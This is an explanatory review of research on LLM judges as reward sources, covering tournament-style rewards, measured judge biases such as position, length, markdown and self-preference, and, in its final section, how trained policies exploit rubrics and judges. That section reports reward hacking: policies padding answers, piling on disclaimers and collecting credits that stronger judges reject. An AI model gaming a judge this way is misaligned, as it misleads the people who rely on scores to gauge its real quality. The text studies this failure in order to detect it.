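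### A knockout tournament as a reward

In training, the competitors are the rollouts that one policy produces for the same task. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace pointwise scores because they found that the scores bunch together as the policy improves, so most rollouts in a group might score between 0.8 and 0.9. When a judge scored the same rollouts repeatedly, its scores for a single rollout varied about as much as its scores for different rollouts. GRPO magnifies these small differences whether or not they are real.

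ArenaRL's judge instead compares two attempts at a time, using a rubric that covers reasoning, tool use and the final answer. It scores both attempts, then scores them again in the opposite order, and the attempt with the higher total wins. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 matches, so the method runs a seeded knockout tournament.

The policy first writes one attempt by always choosing the most probable next word, then seven more with some randomness. The judge compares each of the seven with the first, and the scores give all eight a provisional order. This order seeds a knockout tournament, in which the top seed plays the bottom seed, the second plays the seventh, and so on. Seeding keeps the two best attempts from meeting in the first round, where the loser would be ranked too low. Losers from the same round are ranked by their scores in the matches so far. Seeding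 and the knockout take 7 matches each.

With ranks numbered from 0 for the best to *N* − 1 for the worst, the reward is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The best of eight attempts gets a reward of 1, the second-best gets 0.86, and the worst gets 0. GRPO's usual formula then turns these rewards into advantages.

The main test was Open-Travel, a set of 250 travel-planning tasks in Chinese. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from examples, then trained with one of several rewards. Two judge models compared its plans with stored plans from strong commercial models. The table shows results for different tournament formats with groups of eight.

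| Format | Matches per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Comparison with one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Full round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout used half as many matches as the full round-robin and came within 0.4 percentage points of it overall. The gap was larger on some kinds of task, such as planning routes with several stops, where the round-robin scored 23.3% and the knockout 16.9%.

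With groups of 16, the knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of giving the judge more information. The pointwise judge received only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. The judges in the final test assessed all of these, so ArenaRL trained on more of what the test measured. One of the two test judges, Qwen3-Max, had also supplied the rewards in training. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, so the whole gain is unlikely to be an artefact.

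On a second test, of research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%, counting only attempts that produced a valid report. ArenaRL produced a valid report 99% of the time and GRPO only 17%, because GRPO's attempts often ran out of space. Much of the difference between the methods was therefore in whether they finished a report. The gap was much smaller on ordinary writing tasks, which need no tools. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 on three public benchmarks, GRPO 73.6, and the model before reinforcement learning 72.2. This smaller gap between ArenaRL and GRPO is probably closer to the benefit of ranking alone.

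### Repeated tournaments

A single knockout tournament can easily pick the wrong winner. If the judge picks the better of two attempts 70% of the time, the best of eight attempts wins all three of its matches only 34% of the time. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the tournament several times, with a new random draw each time.

In each round, the method shuffles the remaining attempts and divides them into small groups. The judge reads a group together with a rubric and picks a fixed number of winners, each of which gets one point and goes through to the next round. With eight attempts in groups of two, the champion earns 3 points, the runner-up 2, the two losing semifinalists 1 each, and the other four nothing. After *M* tournaments, the method adds up each attempt's points *s* and rescales them:

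$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The best attempt therefore gets 1 and the worst 0, and any attempt in the required format gets 1 more. The rescaling is meant to keep a large points total from outweighing the format reward. If all eight attempts follow the format, it has almost no effect on the advantages, because GRPO standardises the rewards anyway.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and tested it on a benchmark called Deep Research Bench. They tried groups of two with one winner and groups of four with two winners, each with five values of *M*. The table gives the overall scores after one and two passes through the training data.

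| Reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pointwise score (GRPO) | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Pointwise score per rubric item (GRPO) | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Pointwise score per rubric item (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
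| Groups of two, *M* = 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 1 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 2 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 3 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 4 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 8 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Yang and colleagues' best result, 55.09, is 4.38 points above the strongest alternative. That alternative is GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately, which scored 50.71. They report the gain over the strongest alternative as 4.52 points, which is the difference between their best result and the 50.57 from comparing all pairs.

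The choice of settings matters more than this correction. The setting that scored best after the second pass had scored worst of the ten after the first, and the one that scored best after the first pass later fell behind both GDPO and all-pairs comparison. Nothing in the table suggests that more repeats reliably help. Each result comes from a single training run, which is understandable because a run takes about 1,700 to 3,600 GPU hours, but some of the variation may be chance. If so, picking the best of ten runs inflates the result, just as picking the best of ten private variants inflates a leaderboard score. Averaged over all ten settings, the tournament scored 51.8 after the second pass, only about one point above GDPO and all-pairs comparison.

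The advantage over ordinary GRPO is much larger, so the experiment supports relative rewards over a simple pointwise score. But GDPO also uses pointwise judgments, and it performed as well as the comparison of all pairs. Some of the trouble with pointwise rewards may therefore come from how a method combines the scores rather than from the scores themselves.

To check whether the policy had only learned to score well with its own judge, Yang and colleagues had a different model grade reports from the first-pass versions. The four tournament settings they tested, all with groups of four, scored between 38.6 and 43.1, while comparing all pairs scored 35.5. This is good evidence that the gain carries over to another judge, though both judges belong to the Qwen family. *M* = 2 and *M* = 4 were the two best settings under both judges, but in opposite order. On a medical benchmark, where the tournaments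 used groups of two, the margins were narrow, and only one of four tournament settings beat comparing all pairs (52.54 to 51.69).

Training took 11.5 hours with pointwise scoring, 67.8 hours with three tournaments per group and 88.6 hours with comparisons of all pairs.

### A winner in every group

A ranking always has a first and a last place, even when the attempts are equally good. In ArenaRL, with eight attempts, the rewards are always 1, 0.86, 0.71 and so on down to 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.33, so the eight advantages are always

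+1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

(If the software uses the sample standard deviation, the winner gets +1.43.) For any group size, the winner's advantage is

$$A_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(N-1)}{N+1}}$$

which rises slowly from 1.53 for 8 attempts to 1.63 for 16. The quality of the work doesn't appear in the formula. If eight battery reports are equally good and the judge guesses, training still pushes the policy towards the lucky winner as hard as it would towards a far better report. A single knockout in Tournament-GRPO has a fixed spread too, and with groups of two its champion gets +2.02.

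Ranks also discard the size of each difference. Suppose one report is excellent and the other seven are equally mediocre. An accurate graded score would give the excellent report an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Ranking gives the excellent report +1.53, but it also gives one mediocre report +1.09 and another −1.53, based only on the judge's guesses.

GRPO has a similar weakness with pointwise scores, but a pointwise judge can give all eight reports the same score, and then the group does no harm. ArenaRL has no equivalent. When two attempts receive equal scores in a match, its published algorithm advances the second one listed.

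The damage this does depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. Random guesses favour a different kind of report each time, so they mostly cancel out over many groups, though they make training slower and less stable. A consistent bias, such as picking the longer of two equally good reports, rewards the same trait in group after group, so the policy learns to write longer reports. As the policy improves, its attempts become more alike, and such biases decide the winner more often. The gains in both studies suggest that their judges were still finding real differences, at least on average.

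Allowing ties would be a simple safeguard. Attempts that the judge can't tell apart would share the average of their ranks, so eight equal reports would each get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. The judge could also rank some groups twice. If the two rankings show little agreement, the rewards for those groups are mostly noise.

### A reward curve that cannot show progress

With a pointwise score, a rising average reward at least suggests that the work is improving. But ArenaRL's average reward is 0.5 at every step, because the ranks in a group always add up to the same total. It would stay at 0.5 even if the policy's battery reports got much better or much worse.

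Tournament-GRPO's average reward can shift slightly with the distribution of points, but these shifts don't measure quality either, because the opponents in each tournament are the policy's own latest attempts and improve or decline with it. Yang and colleagues therefore use the reward curve only to check that the calculation is running normally, and measure progress on benchmarks outside the training data.

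## How judges err

Every score, win rate and rating depends on a judge's verdicts, and so do the rewards used to train a policy. Researchers can check a judge for random error by giving it the same work twice and seeing whether its verdict changes. They can check for bias by giving it work whose correct verdict they already know and seeing whether its errors tend in one direction.

### Noise and bias

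Suppose two reports on the German battery market both deserve 70 points out of 100, but one is twice as long. A judge gives the long report 4 extra points on average, and chance moves each of its scores by a standard deviation of 6. If someone averages *n* independent scores, the typical error for the long report is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where *b* is the bias and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A single score is off by about 7.2 points, an average of nine by 4.5, and an average of 36 by 4.1. No number of repeats brings the error below 4.

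Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict can make the result less accurate. If a judge picks the better of two reports 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 verdicts is right 92% of the time. But if the worse report has a feature that biases the judge toward it, so that the judge picks the better one only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time.

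Random error persists even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always chooses its most probable next word. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons at that setting. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdicts varied at all. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that arise when a cloud server processes many requests together, but did not test this.

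Over hundreds of questions, these changes mostly cancelled out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top in all ten runs. A single comparison doesn't benefit from this averaging, and neither does a small group of rollouts, as ArenaRL's noisy pointwise scores showed.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. It took 11 votes to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time, though that majority could itself be wrong. Some of the minority verdicts may be due to position bias rather than chance, because the order of the answers varied between trials.

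A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still be badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But when it judged every pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, whereas each would have won half the time with an unbiased judge.

### Position

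The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, described judges that favoured an answer because of its position or length, or because they had written it themselves. These biases still exist, but their sizes have changed.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) separates bias from noise by counting how many verdicts change when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the answers. It then subtracts the number that change when the same prompt is repeated. If reversing the order changes 12 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, the excess attributed to bias is 8.

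The effect of order beyond noise was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, and at most 6 for five language models from 2026. Studies that don't subtract noise report higher numbers. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order made 76% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts inconsistent, and 25% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

Position bias persists in typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had it, with an excess of up to 24. Several of the eight are adapted from ordinary language models, but it can't be determined from the study which part of the adaptation is responsible for the bias.

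Position bias also depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were only 4 percentage points away from an even split between positions. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the same judge's verdict depended on the order. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

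The order of the answers probably matters most when a judge has little preference between them. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. It is still unclear why some judges favour the first answer and others the second.

### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026) measured these biases in *Judging the Judges* using pairs of answers that should tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In others, the content was identical but one answer used markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

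| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Most model judges seem to favor markdown more than its readability would explain. When two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs, they chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The gap is wide, but the human sample is very small.

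Soumik's test is better evidence about padding than the study by Norman and colleagues, who conclude that length bias has become small. They found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test. But their correlation comes from ordinary answers that differ in quality as well as length, so it can be low even if a judge prefers longer answers when the content is held constant.

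Newer judges may penalize padding too heavily. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five language models from 2026 switched to the other answer too often. Padding makes an answer worse, but the other answer in these pairs was already less clear.

A likely cause of both biases is that judges use visible features as a shortcut for assessing quality. Detailed, well-organised answers are often better, and a model trained on human preferences will also pick up people's tastes. For spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a preference for longer responses of 12.9% among people and 17.3% among model judges.

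### A judge's own work

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Self-preference for an answer is the average rank the other seven models gave it minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

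All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The measure compares judges only with one another, so it can't show whose ranking is right.

Other studies found less self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a small self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own output in Llama 3 8B. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the work and for two judges that gave inflated scores. Neither factor can explain Ansari and colleagues' result, because the answer stays the same and a generous judge can't rank everything first. But the judges in *Self- and Other-Labels*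 were rating selections that models had made, which may carry less of a model's style than a page of medical advice.

When a question is hard, a judge may also prefer its own wrong answer simply because it can't see the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

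The most common explanation for self-preference is familiarity. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges rate text they find predictable higher than people do, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. Familiarity may not be the full explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs only with others that it found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference almost vanished on medical conversations (a ratio of 1.03, where 1 means none) but remained at 1.48 on programming problems.

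### Tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer in a confident, authoritative tone without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won 35.5% of the new comparisons, which suggests that the judges took a confident tone as a sign of quality. The four judges were models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are now old.

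Emotional tone has the opposite effect, even on current judges. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Language models from 2026 were also strongly affected. However, the rewriting may have made the answers less clear, and nobody has checked whether people would still prefer them.

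The same study added invented citations to answers. A typical decision model became less likely to choose an answer that had one, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. A test that puts such features only in worse answers can therefore make a biased judge look accurate. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been reasonable.

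### How far experts and models agree

GDPval's experts agreed with one another about as often as they would if each independently picked the better work 82% of the time. Under that assumption, a perfect judge would agree with a single expert on only 82% of comparisons. The model judge agreed with the experts on 66%, which under the same assumption means it picks the better work about 75% of the time.

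Some of the experts' disagreement probably comes from different priorities rather than error. One reader of the battery report may care most about the forecast and another about the competitors. More judgments would show how common each view is, but they wouldn't reveal a single correct ranking. A difference of a few points between two scores may therefore depend more on who judged than on the work.

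Published agreement rates often look higher than 66%. In Norman and colleagues' study, the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human ones on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini's kappa was only 0.51.

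They attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). But with that value, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The gap more likely arises because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 would then correspond to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. Soumik, who counted ties, found that his best judging set-up agreed with people on 71%.

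A judge's agreement with the labels on one kind of work is also a poor guide to its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on which answer is objectively correct, it came 20th, with a kappa of 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored almost the same as Llama on MT-Bench, reached 0.88 on JudgeBench.

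### Scores or comparisons?

Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when judges compared answers directly, but only 9% when the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

In another test, all the answers followed the same formatting instructions, and the judges were told to assess nothing else, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges reached that verdict 85% to 93% of the time when they scored each answer separately, but only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared answers directly, even though the prompt allowed ties.

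Tripathi and colleagues also found that separate scores reflected real differences between answers, at least where a judge could check a short list of explicit rules. This matters because scores on a coarse scale could be unaffected by distractions simply because they barely change at all. A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 7, for example, would never change its verdict. When the researchers tested answers that broke one or more of the instructions, the larger judges could usually pick these out in either format. When the faulty answers sounded more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, but separate scores did not.

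The case for comparing answers comes from tasks where no list of criteria captures how they differ. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge can't easily put long, varied reports on one consistent scale, so the same score may not mean the same quality for two different questions. In the study of saturated benchmarks, when all the models answered correctly, comparing their answers distinguished the models far better than scoring each answer separately. Yagubyan's judges also often picked a winner between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. Comparing may make judges see differences that aren't there, or the scale may fail to show real ones when both answers average above 9.

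Both findings make sense if comparison is more sensitive than separate scoring to small differences in quality and also to irrelevant differences. Scoring each piece separately against specific items is safer when the requirements can be written down and checked, when the pieces may well be equally good, or when they differ a lot in style. All three conditions apply to a company choosing between battery reports from two different AI systems. Comparison is safer when every draft already meets the requirements and the remaining differences are hard to specify. It is also less risky between two drafts by the same agent, since they usually share a format.

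Separate scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the criteria in a rubric can change which answer scores highest. Even for the judge with the least average bias, balancing the order changed the top answer in 21% to 38% of cases.

### What the repairs leave unrepaired

Judging each pair in both orders, then averaging the results or counting disagreements as ties, cancels position bias. For Lukassen and colleagues' decision models, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points and doubled the number of judgments. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when the two verdicts conflict, one must be right and the other wrong. A conflict therefore shows that the judge is unreliable on that pair, but not which answer is better. Judging in both orders also doesn't correct bias toward an answer's length or tone, which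 are the same in either order.

AlpacaEval's correction for length adjusts a system's overall win rate but, as Ayyagari notes, changes no individual verdict, so it can't help anyone choose between two battery reports. Researchers can also try to remove the influence of length from individual scores, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) did for reward models, which give each answer a single score for use in training. One model picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem 84% of the time when it was the longer one and 50% when it was the shorter one. After the correction, both figures were about 46%, so the model had lost its length bias but also any ability to recognise a correct solution. Another model improved from 56% to 76% when the correct solution was longer and did no worse when it was shorter.

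Panels of judges from different model families reduce the effect of self-preference. If a panel averages the ranks from eight judges and one judge wrote the answer, a bias of 1.22 places shifts the average by only 0.15 places. A second judge can also expose errors that repeated runs of the first can't. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should clearly beat the other. For 12 of the pairs, the expected winner came out ahead in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came out ahead with every judge for only 8 pairs.

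A panel of judges can't remove mistakes that its members share. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the prompts that misled decision models were largely the ones that misled language models, with a correlation of 0.95. Models from different companies may therefore vote for the same wrong answer.

Hiding authorship is easy and prevents a judge from favouring a famous name, but it doesn't eliminate self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found a self-preference of 1.22 places with names hidden. Revealing the names weakened the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so it must come mainly from the text itself. Removing it would mean rewriting every answer in a common style, which could change the quality.

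Some judges do better when asked to go through the criteria one by one and explain their reasoning. By adding this instruction and judging each pair in both orders, Soumik raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could have been chance. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference both with and without a list of criteria. A person can check a judge's written reasons, but a judge can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict, as one did when it praised a faulty derivation in quantum physics.

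Of these repairs, only expert labels allow the judge to be compared with something other than a model. *DIAL* (2026) corrects several judges for order effects, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust their combined verdict towards human preferences. A small sample of labels can expose a very poor judge, but it can't rank good ones. With 100 labelled comparisons, an agreement rate of 66% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 400 it is still almost 5. At GDPval's pace of more than an hour per comparison, 400 labels would take an expert over ten weeks of full-time work. The labels also contain the experts' own biases, so a judge that shares their preference for long reports would pass the check.

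## How optimisation exploits rubrics and judges

A judge that slightly favours long reports makes a small error when it scores a finished report. During training the error can grow, because the policy learns from the scores to write more of whatever the judge overrates.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score for an answer *y* as the sum of three parts:

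$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's real quality, *B* is what the judge's biases add or take away, and ε is noise. They define reward hacking as training in which the average of *B* rises while average quality stays level or falls. The policy can learn to raise *B* because biases, unlike noise, respond to features of the answer such as length and tone.

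A score with room to rise keeps rewarding both quality and bias, and the training algorithm receives only their total. Suppose that in a group of battery reports, quality has a standard deviation of 6 points, bias 3 and noise 4, all independent and normally distributed. If a report scores 10 points above the group's average, then on average 5.9 of those points come from quality, 1.5 from bias and 2.6 from noise. Once the policy consistently writes good reports, the standard deviation of quality falls to 2 points. On average, a 10-point lead then consists of 1.4 points from quality, 3.1 from bias and 5.5 from noise. Training now favours bias more than twice as strongly as quality, although the judge hasn't changed.

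In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against a learned reward model and scored the outputs with a better "gold" model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with rubric scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap judge to score its answers. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

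### Credit that better judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes. In judge failure, the judge credits a rubric item that the answer doesn't meet. In rubric failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

Researchers studying judge failure trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, on medical and on science questions, each with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They kept all other settings identical. They compared the judges with a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training. On answers from the model before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of each.

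Every 25 training steps, they looked at the items that the training judge had only just begun to credit, and asked what share the panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

The exploitation rate is the total points for new credits that the panel unanimously rejects, divided by the total points for all new credits. Both totals cover every question at one checkpoint, and a credit is new if the training judge didn't give it at the previous checkpoint. Suppose the only new credits are in a battery report, for a primary source (5 points), stated assumptions (3) and competitors' shares (2). If the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for assumptions, the exploitation rate is 3/10.

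With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points when trained on the medical questions with the weak judge.

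The rate could rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge, because as real improvements run out, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays the same. But other measurements confirm that quality stopped improving. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Mahmoud and colleagues put the weak-judge model's loss at a quarter of its earlier gain, though the scores in their table work out to about a fifth. Either way, exploitation undid only part of the real progress.

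The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76, so the panel is a better reference than the weak judge but not clearly better than the strong one. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved, although counting only unanimous rejections makes this less likely.

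Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 rejected credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases, the item asked for several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that supplied only some of them. For example, a battery report might earn the credit for competitors' market shares by just naming the competitors. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as an assumption that a reader could guess from the forecast. In the other 29.4%, the judge credited an answer that matched the item's topic but not its exact claim. Such an answer might give a figure for the European market when the item asked for the German one.

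The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect basic limits of rubric checking rather than the weaknesses of one model, but two judges from the same company are limited evidence for that. A third of the cases involved a rubric item that joined two requirements, so splitting such items should prevent many of these errors.

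### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calculating the exploitation rate requires running three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a cheaper signal that needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its context.

The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric included in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those answers is with the rubric and without it. The gap is

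$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because an answer is more probable under the instructions that produced it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

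In all four runs the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it gave no reason to stop. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so stopping late did little harm in these runs.

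The method depends on the policy being able to write good answers when it sees the rubric. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this before any training. On medical questions, the panel gave it 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. But the gap between the policy with and without the rubric probably can't reveal that a rubric is flawed. If a rubric rewards padding, answers written to satisfy it will be padded too, and the gap will close as the policy learns to pad.

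### A rubric that leaves things out

To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the base model, the same model before training. Three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

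The table shows the average ratings the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last two columns show results for the same test on HealthBench, whose questions weren't used in training.

| Quality rated | Base model | Trained model | Base model, HealthBench | Trained model, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
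| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness separately, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. These instructions weren't neutral between long and short answers. Lukassen and colleagues also found that recent judges may punish padding too heavily. For both reasons, the 78.4% may overstate how much worse the trained model's answers were. The decline in overall quality was also much smaller on HealthBench, at 0.24 points compared with 1.02.

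Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the base model when they were judged without a rubric.

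Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics usually reward. They had a model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% was for being correct or for avoiding something. This imbalance is understandable, because someone writing a rubric for the battery report can list the facts it should contain, but not every way it might mislead the manufacturer.

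The policy improved on inclusion items, which carried most of the weight. Its answers met 42.5% of these items, up from 27.6%, but the share of correctness and avoidance items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add without knowing any more medicine. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is correlational. For a given question, checkpoints whose answers met more inclusion items also tended to produce longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more false claims (0.20). Several of these quantities could have risen together just because training continued. The number of inclusion items met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false, so the answers may have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

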